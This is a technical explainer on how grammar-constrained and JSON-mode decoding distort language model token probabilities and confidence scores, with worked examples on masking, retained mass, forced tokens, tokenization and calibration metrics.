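# How grammar-constrained and JSON-mode decoding distorts language model token probabilities

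## Token probabilities, schemas and calibration

Grammar-constrained decoding makes a language model produce text in a fixed format, most often JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. At every step, it blocks any continuation that would break the format. A typical user is a company whose software sends each customer email to a model for sorting and requires a reply such as `{"label": "refund"}`, where the label must be refund, billing or other. The model's server also returns a log-probability for each piece of the reply. The software converts the label's log-probability to a percentage and treats it as the model's confidence. It files the email automatically if the percentage is above 90% and otherwise passes it to a member of staff.

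OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a developer guide that the company has since archived, suggests tagging articles automatically above a probability threshold and sending the rest to manual review. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* gives 90% as an example threshold and also proposes flagging cases where the two most likely labels have similar scores. These methods only work if the probability tracks something the user cares about, which depends on what it is a probability of and how format enforcement has changed it.

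### From logits to the probability of a string

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them and Gemma 3 about 262,000, according to Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*. At each position the network outputs one number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

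p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A sampler then draws a token from these probabilities or, in greedy decoding, takes the most likely one. The model appends the token to the text and computes probabilities for the next one.

Servers report the natural logarithm of p(v) because the probabilities of long texts become too small to handle comfortably. A log-probability of 0 means a probability of 100%, −0.69 means about 50% and −2.3 about 10%. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model classified a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. It labelled the headline "Art" with a log-probability of −0.028, or 97.23%, and gave "Sports" 1.39%.

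Many labels take more than one token. The probability of a sequence y, given a prompt x, is the product of its next-token probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) · p(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · p(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, point to a sentiment dataset whose labels include "very positive" and "very negative". Both start with the token "very", so a program that reads only the first token's log-probability cannot tell them apart. The probability of a full label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, and its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. If "very" has probability 0.6 and "positive" then has probability 0.9, "very positive" has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

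Each additional token multiplies a label's probability by a number no greater than 1, so long labels tend to score lower. A common remedy is to divide the label's summed log-probability by its number of tokens. However, *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) explains, for biomedical labels of three to five tokens, that a softmax over the summed log-probabilities gives the model's own conditional distribution over the candidate strings, while the length-averaged version is a heuristic without that interpretation.

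The same string can often be split into tokens in several ways. For example, three opening brackets might be one token, two or three. Strictly, the string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations, but most software ignores this, and a server normally returns only the probability of the tokenization the model produced.

### Describing the valid outputs

To block invalid text, a program needs an exact description of valid text. The simplest tool is the regular expression, a pattern for strings. For example, `^@[a-zA-Z0-9_]+$` matches usernames made up of an @ followed by letters, digits or underscores. A finite-state machine can check such a pattern by reading the string from left to right. It has a fixed number of states and no other memory, so it cannot track the arbitrarily deep nesting of brackets that JSON allows.

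Context-free grammars can describe nesting. A grammar has four parts: terminal symbols, which appear in the finished text; non-terminal symbols, which stand for pieces still to be filled in; production rules, which say how to fill them; and a start symbol. The two rules S → `0` and S → `[` S `]` generate `0`, `[0]`, `[[0]]` and so on, to any depth. A pushdown automaton can recognise the strings a context-free grammar generates. It is in effect a finite-state machine with a stack, which here records the brackets still open.

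Most developers instead write a JSON Schema, which *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes as a meta-language for the structure of JSON data. A schema can specify the type of each property, the length of an array, or the pattern a string must match. An *enum* lists the permitted values of a field, and the email sorter would use one for its three labels. Software can then compile the schema to a regular expression and the expression to a finite-state machine, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. OpenAI compiles schemas to a context-free grammar instead, because some schemas refer to themselves. For example, a page element may contain other page elements, to any depth.

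### Prompting, JSON mode and schema enforcement

A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt. This often works but isn't guaranteed to, according to an introduction on the blog of vLLM, an open-source engine for running models. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists broken syntax, missing fields and inconsistent data types as common problems.

JSON mode guarantees that the output parses as JSON but does not enforce a schema, so the email sorter could return `{"category": 7}`. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that if the prompt does not also ask for JSON, the model may emit whitespace until it hits the token limit, since JSON permits whitespace between its elements.

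Schema enforcement allows only outputs with a prescribed structure. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), reported that training alone brought a new model to 93% on the company's benchmark of complex schemas, and that adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100%. Output can still fail to match the schema if the model refuses an unsafe request or reaches a length limit before finishing. Anthropic also offers schema enforcement on its current Claude models.

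The choice matters much more for some models than for others. Li and colleagues tested three small models on 99 extraction tasks and counted a reply as correct only if it matched the reference object exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct replies with greedy decoding.

| Model | Prompt only | Any valid JSON | Prescribed schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64.7 | 64.7 | 67.7 |
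| Gemma 3 270M | 28.3 | 29.3 | 56.6 |

Forcing valid JSON barely helped, presumably because even these very small models rarely get the syntax wrong. Forcing the right keys and types helped a lot in two of three cases, but larger models have less room to improve.

### One decoding step

Suppose the email sorter's model has written `{"label": "` so far. For simplicity, assume only four tokens in the vocabulary matter here: `refund`, `billing`, `other` and the capitalised `Refund`. One step runs as follows.

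1. A grammar engine, a program that runs beside the model, keeps a parser state: a record of where the text so far stands in the grammar. From it the engine works out the token mask, the list of tokens that the grammar allows next. A token v is on the list if some further string y exists such that prefix, v and y together form a valid output. Here the list is `refund`, `billing` and `other`.
2. The network computes its logits in the usual way, with no regard to the mask. Say they are 3.0 for `refund`, 2.0 for `billing`, 0.0 for `other` and 2.5 for `Refund`.
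3. The server sets the logit of every token outside the mask to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) = 0, `Refund` drops out.
4. Softmax rescales what remains. `refund` gets about 0.71, `billing` 0.26 and `other` 0.04. Without the mask `refund` would have had 0.49, so its probability has risen although the network's output is the same.
5. The sampler draws a token, say `refund`. The engine advances the parser state past it, and the next mask will demand a closing quotation mark.

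The engine recomputes the mask before each token because the set of valid tokens changes as the output grows. In OpenAI's example, an opening brace is valid as the first character of an object but not after the model has written `{"val`. Applying the mask at every step until the output is complete guarantees that the output is valid, but does not sample it from the model's own distribution over valid outputs.

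Before chatbots, researchers used constrained decoding for parsing and code generation, but the constraints were finite-state automata or prefix trees that took real engineering work to build. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), Saibo Geng and colleagues argued for a general method. They wrote grammars for 14 language-processing tasks and used an incremental parser to find the allowed tokens at each step, so that a user need only write the grammar. They also noted that nobody could apply the method to OpenAI's models, because the company's interface did not expose the full next-token distribution. OpenAI built masking into its own servers a year later. For open models, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *XGrammar-2* an engine that masks invalid tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, and they have integrated it into the serving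 frameworks vLLM and SGLang.

### Calibration and discrimination

The company's 90% rule requires the confidence score to have two separate properties. The first is calibration, which means that about nine in ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 should be right. The second is discrimination, which means that right answers should score higher than wrong ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

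ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects both discrimination and calibration. Cook and Song's version is the mean squared difference between the confidence in the chosen label and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

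Take two systems that label the same ten emails, and let each get seven right. System A reports 0.70 every time. System B reports 0.99 on the seven it gets right and 0.85 on the three it gets wrong. With bins of width 0.1, the scores are these:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| System B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.217 | 1.00 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but it assigns every email a constant 0.70, so its scores are useless for deciding which emails a person should read. System B's scores are much too high on its wrong answers, yet a threshold of 0.9 picks out exactly the three mistakes. The two systems have nearly the same Brier score. System B is also easier to fix, because the company can use emails with known labels to map 0.85 to a lower number without changing the ranking, while remapping System A's constant score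 can't produce a ranking.

Cook and Song found that asking models to state their confidence on a verbal scale gave the best calibration overall, but significantly worse discrimination than methods based on token probabilities. However, *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) found that token probabilities also discriminated poorly on invoices with 55 fields, of which leading models got 26% wrong. The average log-probability of a field reached an AUROC of only 0.705, and any practical threshold let everything through. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes LinkedIn's profile labeller, which rescales the probabilities of YES and NO to sum to 1 and accepts a label if its score is above a cut-off. Engineers can tune the cut-off on validation data, but the paper states that the rescaling does not calibrate the scores.

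### Three meanings of "model belief"

People often call a token probability the model's belief in its answer. That phrase can refer to three quantities.

The softmax output gives the probability that the model writes a particular string. A model asked which city hosts the headquarters of the United Nations might write "New York City" with probability 0.45, "New York" with 0.30 and "NYC" with 0.15. No single string has a high probability, even though all three name the same city.

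But all three strings name the same place, so the probability of that *meaning* is 0.90. Calculating this probability requires deciding which strings count as equivalent, which depends on the task. *Task-Aware Calibration* (2026) maps a model's outputs into a space of answers that matter for the task and calibrates the resulting distribution, which it calls the model's latent beliefs.

The company sorting emails wants a third probability, that the answer is true. The softmax does not tie this to the other two. A model that has learned a common misconception will state it, in every phrasing, with probability close to 1. *Beyond Logprobs* describes a case that is probably more common, in which the scanner garbles a figure on an invoice and the model copies the garbled figure with high probability at every token. Some methods ask the model about truth directly. P(True), which Cook and Song test,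 shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and compares the probabilities of the two replies. But this still compares strings the model might write, and only a check against known answers can show whether the comparison tracks the truth.

A schema brings the probability of a string closer to the probability of its meaning. If the enum offers one string per category, the model can no longer output variants such as `Refund` and `refund request`, and each permitted string stands for one meaning. The schema doesn't make the probability a better estimate of whether the answer is correct, and it can make it a worse one. If an email is a job application and the enum has no suitable value, the model must still pick one, and the rescaled probabilities will add up to 1. OpenAI warns developers that input unrelated to the schema can lead to made-up values, and suggests telling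 the model what to return then.

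## What the mask does to one token's probability

Masking multiplies the probability of every allowed token by the same factor. Let p_t(v) be the model's raw probability for token v at step t, and let A_t be the set of tokens that the grammar allows there. The retained mass Z_t is the total raw probability of the allowed tokens, and the masked probability q_t(v) is the raw probability divided by it:

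Z_t = Σ_{u ∈ A_t} p_t(u)

q_t(v) = p_t(v) / Z_t if v is in A_t, and 0 otherwise

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) gives the rule in this form. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls Z_t the feasible mass. q_t(v) is the probability that the next token is v, given that the next token is allowed.

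Masking preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two allowed tokens, because Z_t cancels when we divide them, giving q_t(a) / q_t(b) = p_t(a) / p_t(b). If one allowed token was twice as likely as another before the mask, it is still twice as likely after it. Since log q_t(v) = log p_t(v) − log Z_t, masking changes every allowed token's log-probability by the same constant.

Reddy and colleagues also point out that no other distribution over the allowed tokens has a lower KL divergence from the raw distribution. For any distribution r on the allowed tokens,

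KL(r ‖ p_t) = KL(r ‖ q_t) + log(1/Z_t)

The first term on the right is zero only when r equals q_t, and the second is the same for every r. So masking makes the smallest change that can enforce the constraint, and its size is log(1/Z_t). This minimum is only 0.01 when the retained mass Z_t is 0.99, but it rises to 4.6 when Z_t is 0.01.

### A yes-or-no field

Suppose the company that sorts emails also asks whether the customer has paid, and its schema allows only "yes" and "no". After the opening quotation mark of the answer field, model A assigns a probability of 0.90 to "unclear", 0.06 to "yes", 0.03 to "no" and 0.01 to everything else. Model B assigns 0.66 to "yes", 0.33 to "no" and 0.01 to everything else.

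| | Model A, raw | Model A, masked | Model B, raw | Model B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| no | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| all other tokens | 0.91 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| retained mass | 0.09 | | 0.99 | |

The mask multiplies model A's "yes" probability by about eleven and leaves model B's almost unchanged. Software that receives only the masked probabilities can't tell the two models apart, and a model with raw values of 0.0006 and 0.0003 would also produce the same numbers. If the software has both the raw and masked probabilities for a single token, it can divide the raw one by the masked one to recover the retained mass (0.06 / 0.67 = 0.09). Whether a server returns raw or masked probabilities depends on its software.

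Masking can also change how different emails rank by their probability of "yes". Suppose model A gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.35 for a second email. Its masked "yes" is 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63, lower than the first email's 0.67, although its raw "yes" is ten times as high. Masking preserves the ratios between allowed tokens only within one step of one reply, so a company that ranks emails by masked confidence may send different ones to its staff than if it used raw confidence.

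Many programs do the same rescaling without a grammar engine. The score of LinkedIn's labeller in *From Generation to Scoring* depends only on the gap between the YES and NO logits, because the rescaling removes the logits of all other tokens. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) also rescales its two labels, U (unsafe) and S (safe), but stores the full-vocabulary probabilities and the labels' combined mass as a control. This seems like good practice, since the softmax produces those numbers anyway.

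### What the missing probability was

In the example, most of the missing probability was on "unclear", a hedged answer that a schema with a third value would have kept. Under the two-value schema, 0.67 is how often the model would write "yes" if it had to write one of the two words.

The probability missing from the allowed tokens can also belong to a refusal. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) measures the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a model's first token, and notes that evasive replies such as "As an AI model I cannot..." put probability on "As" instead. If a program then rescales "yes" and "no", it reports an opinion even when the model's most likely reply was a refusal to give one.

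The mass may also be on a preamble. Reddy and colleagues describe a prompt that requires JSON, where most of the first token's probability is on openings like "Ok" and very little is on the opening brace. That split reflects the model's conversational style and has little to do with its answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested how much openings matter by forcing each of the 20 most likely first tokens in turn and letting the model finish. Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on the top token, yet its share of correct answers was almost the same whichever token came first. In a base model, one without chat training, the share fell from 70.0% with the most likely token to 55.3% with the twentieth. These were openings of worked solutions rather than labels or braces, but the results suggest that a very low retained mass at the first token can be harmless.

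Alternatively, the model may have preferred a different form of an allowed answer. The commonsense study notes that some tokenizers have several tokens for "yes", which differ in capitals or spacing, and that all of them should count. *Lost in Space* (2025) notes that a word with a leading space and the same word without one are distinct tokens, even though people can't see the difference in the decoded text. If the 0.90 in the example had been on the capitalised `Yes`, the probability of a yes in either form would be 0.96, and the masked 0.67 would be far too low. If the 0.90 had been on `No`, the probability of a no would be 0.93, and the same masked 0.67 for "yes" would reverse the answer.

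Finally, the removed mass may be on formatting that doesn't affect meaning, such as a line break where the schema requires compact JSON. A low retained mass is therefore a reason to check which tokens the mask removed, but we can't infer from it alone whether the masked probability is too high, too low or about right.

Measured values of the retained mass are often well below 1. Reddy and colleagues had six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters answer the 500 competition problems of MATH500 in JSON, and reported a retained mass between 0.46 (Llama 3.2 1B) and 0.80 (Qwen2.5 7B). When each model first wrote a free-text draft and then produced the JSON with the draft in its context, the retained mass rose to between 0.74 and 0.92. The schema was the same both times, so the retained mass depends on the context as well as the grammar.

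### Forced tokens

At many positions in a JSON object, the grammar allows exactly one token s. The retained mass Z_t is then p_t(s), so the masked probability is p_t(s) / p_t(s) = 1, whether the raw probability was 0.999 or one in a million. The masked log-probability is therefore always 0, and only Z_t still contains the token's raw probability.

Forced tokens can badly inflate averages. If model A's reply consists of six forced tokens and the word "yes", the masked log-probabilities are six zeros and −0.41, which average −0.058 per token. That average corresponds to a probability of 94%, which passes the company's 90% threshold. But "yes", the only token that wasn't forced, had a masked probability of 67% and a raw probability of 6%.

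The same thing can happen by accident when an interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the moral values they express, rescales the probabilities of the labels 0 and 1 to sum to 1. If the label the model did not choose is missing from the top 20, the chosen one gets probability 1.0. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) handles missing survey options more carefully, by estimating their probabilities from the probability left outside the top 20. If it finds no usable option, it assigns every option the same probability, so a model that was about to write something else appears to have no preference.

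Although forced tokens have a masked probability of 1, they still become context for everything after them. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in an object with a single answer field. The retained mass was close to zero for the first tokens and never reached 0.53. The model answered 27 with probability 0.46, but the correct answer is 14. Since 27 is the value of 2x − 1, the model presumably stopped before solving for x because the format left no room for intermediate steps. When it wrote a free-text draft first, it answered 14 with a probability close to 1. The text before the answer changed the raw probabilities of 27 and 14. Rescaling can't explain this difference, because it preserves the ratio between them at that step.

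Le isolated this effect by changing only the name of a JSON key that the decoder enforces, from the neutral `steps` to `Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps`. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the longer key raised Qwen2.5-7B from 81.3% to 89.1% correct and lowered Llama-3.2-3B from 60.5% to 48.5%. These changes would be almost undetectable from the masked probabilities of the key's own tokens, because the key is fixed text under either wording.

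### Grammars describe characters, models write tokens

The formula assumes that A_t includes every token that could begin or continue a valid output. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains why finding all of these tokens is hard. A parser reads the grammar's terminal symbols, such as a quotation mark, a comma or a whole number, but a model's token may cover several terminals or only a fragment of one. For example, many vocabularies have a single token for a quotation mark followed by a comma, which ends a string and starts the next item.

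A simple engine looks up which terminals may come next and allows only the tokens that match one of them. It therefore blocks tokens that span two terminals, even when their text is valid. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) calls these bridge tokens. In its example, a model is writing a person's details as JSON and has just produced an opening brace and a line break. Its most likely next token combines whitespace with a quotation mark. The simple mask allows only whitespace, a quotation mark or a closing brace, and the model produces a tab. It then continues with tabs around the punctuation, a layout it would hardly ever produce unconstrained.

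This is a different fault from the loss of Z_t. A mask without bridge tokens understates the retained mass, inflates the probabilities of the tokens that remain and removes token sequences that were valid all along. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a method minimally invasive if it can still generate every valid output that the unconstrained model can generate. Their decoder, DOMINO, meets this standard by working out in advance which sequences of terminals, or parts of terminals, each vocabulary token can cover. They tested it on GSM8K problems with answers in JSON:

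| Correct answers (%) | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 41.5 | 15.5 |
| Mask without bridge tokens | 30.8 | 0.0 |
| DOMINO, all bridge tokens allowed | 41.8 | 15.7 |

Without the bridge tokens, Llama-2 could not produce a list of more than one object. At least in this experiment, the faulty mask caused the entire loss of accuracy, and enforcing the format correctly did not reduce accuracy.

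Templates cause a related problem. To save time, some libraries insert fixed text such as field names, already split into tokens, and let the model fill only the gaps. The token splits and spacing may differ from what the model would have generated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compared outputs by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for likelier text. One short JSON answer had a perplexity of 4.17 unconstrained and between 24.5 and 26.75 with templates from the Guidance library. Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K fell to 34.5% with such templates and recovered to 40.3% when a Guidance grammar let the model generate its own whitespace.

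Mainstream engines have caught up with DOMINO, which is nearly three years old. According to *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026), Outlines, XGrammar and LLGuidance don't tie a string to one particular split into tokens. But the mistake is still easy to make in a custom decoder. In *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) built one that restricts a model to recommending existing software services in a comma-separated list. Their tokenizer often merged the comma with the characters before it, but their automaton required a separate comma token, so the output ended after one service. They fixed this by replacing the comma with a dedicated separator token.

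### One string, many token sequences

If an engine allows every way of splitting valid text into tokens, including unusual ones, even fixed text rarely leaves only one allowed token. Where the grammar requires the word `answer`, the mask may allow `answer`, `ans` and `a`, so `answer` gets a probability slightly below 1.

A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, and that split is the text's canonical tokenization. Models see only canonical sequences in training, but the softmax also gives every other sequence some probability. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) count hundreds of token sequences for the string "Hello, world" and find that the canonical one is the most likely. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text.

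For a short label, the one sequence that a server reports usually has close to the string's total probability. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) found that the canonical sequence holds most of a string's probability, and that much of the rest is on sequences that differ only in splitting one token in two. Over long texts, the small chances of departing from the canonical sequence add up. Vieira, Liu and colleagues removed all non-canonical sequences from Llama 3.1 8B's distribution and rescaled the rest, which improved its log-loss on held-out text by about 1.4 bits per string. By their theory, this gain equals −log₂ of the share of generated sequences that are canonical from start to finish, so that share is about 38%.

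A token's probability can depend heavily on where the token boundaries fall. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The next token was " one", including the leading space, with probability 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" dropped to 0.0000005. The tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word after it, so training text almost never contains a lone space token followed by "one". A template that ends its fixed text with a space can lower the probability of the value that follows in the same way.

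A common remedy, token healing, deletes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to begin with the deleted characters. This works for the proverb but not for "Hello, worl", which GPT-2 splits into pieces that end in " wor" and "l". Token healing deletes only the "l", so " wor" remains and the model generates "worlwide". The exact solution is to sum over all token sequences whose text starts with the given characters. There can be exponentially many, but Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues show that searching a few likely ones comes close. For "Hello, worl", a single sequence ending in the token " world" has 98% of the probability.

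It is less clear how often grammar masks push a model onto an unusual split. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) describes a case in which greedy decoding wrote an indent as four single-space tokens and then kept using short tokens, splitting "house" into "h", "ous" and "e". The output took about 40% more tokens. The top options for the first token were so close in probability that a second runtime, with slightly different arithmetic, produced the canonical version from the start. However, *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* compared a mask that allows any split with one that allows only canonical splits. Qwen3-8B produced identical token sequences under both masks in all 400 greedy samples when choosing a value from an enum with between 500 and 5,000 entries. The two results are compatible if unusual splits occur mainly in whitespace and layout, where several splits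 look equally natural, and much less in the text of labels.

Models also tolerate unusual token splits fairly well in text they read. *Broken Tokens?* found them robust on a range of tasks, though *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that this varies by language. Unusual splits are still a risk for confidence scores, because two replies with the same text can have different log-probabilities if the model split them differently.

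### Lower entropy, lower probability

At each step, Fan and colleagues compared the log-probability of the token chosen under the constraint with that of the token chosen without it. The gap grew as the model's unconstrained output became less reliable. Where only 20% of the raw outputs were valid, the gap averaged about 0.5 per token, so the constrained token was typically about 0.6 times as probable as the unconstrained one. They also saw sharp local drops in log-probability where the model put high probability on a bracket, a separator or a merged token that the automaton did not allow.

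They also found that the constraints consistently lowered entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and described this as a reduction in uncertainty. Some of the drop follows from arithmetic, because any forced token has zero entropy and a short list of options has a lower maximum entropy than the whole vocabulary. Their masking rule, as printed, also leaves out the division by Z_t. If they computed entropy from those undivided numbers, it could only fall, because the mask would only remove non-negative terms from the sum.

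After the division, entropy can rise or fall. If we count "everything else" as one token, model A's raw distribution in the yes-or-no example has an entropy of 0.41 nats. The masked distribution, 0.67 against 0.33, has 0.64. The model was nearly certain to write "unclear", and the mask replaced that with a much more even split between the two allowed answers. So a mask often lowers entropy, but not always, and lower entropy under a mask is poor evidence that the model has become surer of its answer.

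### First tokens that disagree with the written answer

If masking only removed irrelevant text, the most likely allowed token should match the answer the model would give without the mask. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *My Answer is C*. They recorded which option letter had the highest probability of being the reply's first token, which is the letter greedy decoding would pick under a mask that allows only those letters. Then they let the model write freely and used a classifier, 99% accurate on survey answers, to identify the option it chose.

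On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two methods disagreed in up to 66% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, but not all of it, and asking the model to begin with a single letter only partly reduced it. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, disagreement ranged from 9% (Mixtral 8x7b) to 51% (Llama2-7b-Chat). Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in the moral scenarios category, but the first-token method still extracted an answer to each.

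Models usually scored lower when judged by their first token than by their written answer. Llama2-7b-Chat scored 41.0% on MMLU by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found a wider gap for Gemma-7b (50.8% by written answers, 30.2% by first tokens) and almost none for a newer Mistral 7B (53.6% and 53.2%). The prompt also swayed first tokens more than written answers. When it included a sample question answered with "C", Llama2-70b-Chat's most likely first letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

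These models are old, and the larger and better-tuned ones already did much better, so the rates are probably lower today. The experiments also didn't force any text at the start of the reply, whereas a JSON schema first forces a brace, a key and a quotation mark, after which a bare letter is a far more natural continuation. This should raise the retained mass at the answer, but the letter may still differ from what the model would have written without the constraint.

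A high retained mass doesn't guarantee that the masked probabilities reflect the model's answer either. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes replies that open with an irrelevant token, such as "I believe the answer is A", from replies that open with a valid label used as an ordinary word, such as "A possible answer could be C". In the second case, the mask allows "A" and its full probability counts towards option A, even though the sentence picks option C. The mask checks only whether some valid output starts with "A", not how likely the model was to complete one.

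## How step-by-step masking changes the probability of whole outputs

Local masking masks invalid tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities at each step, without accounting for how likely the model is to complete a valid output afterwards. It therefore produces some valid outputs far more often, and others less often, than sampling from the unmasked model and keeping only the valid outputs would.

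### Two distributions over valid outputs

Suppose we let the model write freely many times, discard every invalid output and keep the rest. The valid outputs then appear in the proportions the model gave them. If p(x) is the raw probability of a complete output x, the survivors follow the grammar-conditional distribution:

p*(x) = p(x) / Z_C for valid x, and 0 otherwise

Z_C = Σ p(x), summed over all valid x

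Z_C, the overall valid mass, is the probability that one unconstrained sample is valid. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the task of sampling from the model's distribution conditioned on the output being valid. Sampling without constraints and discarding invalid outputs achieves this exactly, but it takes 1/Z_C attempts on average to get a valid output, and Z_C is often tiny.

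Local masking needs only one attempt. It draws each token from the masked probabilities, so the probability of a complete output is the product of p_t(x_t) / Z_t over its n steps:

q(x) = p(x) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n)

Reddy and colleagues point out that this divisor depends on the output, because each retained mass depends on the text before it. The target divides every output by the same constant. Dividing one formula by the other gives the distortion of a single output:

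q(x) / p*(x) = Z_C / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n)

Local masking over-produces an output when the product of the retained masses along it is smaller than Z_C. Z_C is also the mean of this product over the outputs that local masking generates, provided that decoding always terminates, because q(x) times the product is p(x), and p(x) sums to Z_C over all valid outputs. Masking therefore favours outputs that pass through steps with unusually low retained mass. Some corrections use the inverse of the ratio as an importance weight.

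When the mask blocks a token, rescaling gives its probability to the other tokens at that step, and so only to outputs with the same beginning. The grammar-conditional distribution instead shares it among all valid outputs, in proportion to their raw probabilities. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that writes AA, AB, BA and BB equally often. If AA is banned, each of the other three should have probability 1/3, but local masking gives AB 1/2. If the model still starts with A half the time but follows it with B only once in 10,000 times, local masking still gives AB 1/2, although its grammar-conditional probability is about 0.0001.

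Factors from steps that every valid output shares cancel out of the ratio. If the model gives the opening brace a probability of 0.02, and all valid outputs start with that brace, the factor 0.02 appears in both the product and Z_C. The conversational openings that Reddy and colleagues describe can therefore make the retained mass very low without favouring one valid output over another.

### One string that starts with 0

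Park and colleagues use a grammar that accepts 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through this example for a model that writes 0 and 1 with equal probability and always stops after five digits. Each of the 32 strings has a raw probability of 1/32, so Z_C is 17/32 and each valid string has a target probability of 1/17.

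Under local masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, since the grammar allows either digit there. After a 0, the grammar allows only another 0 at each of the four remaining steps, so each of those steps has a retained mass of 1/2. The product of these masses is 1/16, so q(00000) = (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2. The mask blocks no tokens after a first digit of 1, so each string that starts with 1 keeps its raw probability of 1/32.

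| | Raw | Local masking | Grammar-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| each string starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| all 15 invalid strings | 15/32 | 0 | 0 |

Local masking makes 00000 8.5 times as frequent as it should be and cuts every other valid string to about half its proper share.

Park and colleagues tested the same grammar on a real model, Mixtral 8x7B, by asking it for a binary string that ends with a 1. It complied about 90% of the time without constraints, but only 30% of the time under the mask. Once the decoder writes 0 as the first digit, the grammar allows only 00000, which breaks the instruction. In the paper's illustrative probabilities, the model has a 45% chance of starting with 0 but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of writing exactly 00000 and then stopping.

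### A label that the schema leaves out

The same thing can happen in an ordinary JSON field. Suppose the company that sorts emails changes its labels to `billing` and `technical_hardware`. For one email, the model gives the token `technical` a probability of 0.6 and `billing` 0.4. After `technical`, it gives `_support` 0.95 and `_hardware` 0.05, but the schema doesn't allow `technical_support`. Assume every other token in the reply has probability 1.

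| Label | Raw | Product of retained masses | Local masking | Grammar-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `technical_support` | 0.57 | | 0 | 0 |
| `technical_hardware` | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| `billing` | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

At the first token of the label, the mask changes nothing, because both `technical` and `billing` can start a valid label. After `technical`, the mask blocks `_support`, so `_hardware` becomes a forced token with a masked probability of 1. The masked log-probabilities are −0.51 and 0, so the software computes a confidence of 60%. If the model instead generated replies without the mask and we kept only those with one of the two valid labels, about 7% (0.03 / 0.43) would have the label `technical_hardware`. Step-by-step masking moved all of the 0.57 probability of `technical_support` to `technical_hardware`, the only valid label that starts with `technical`.

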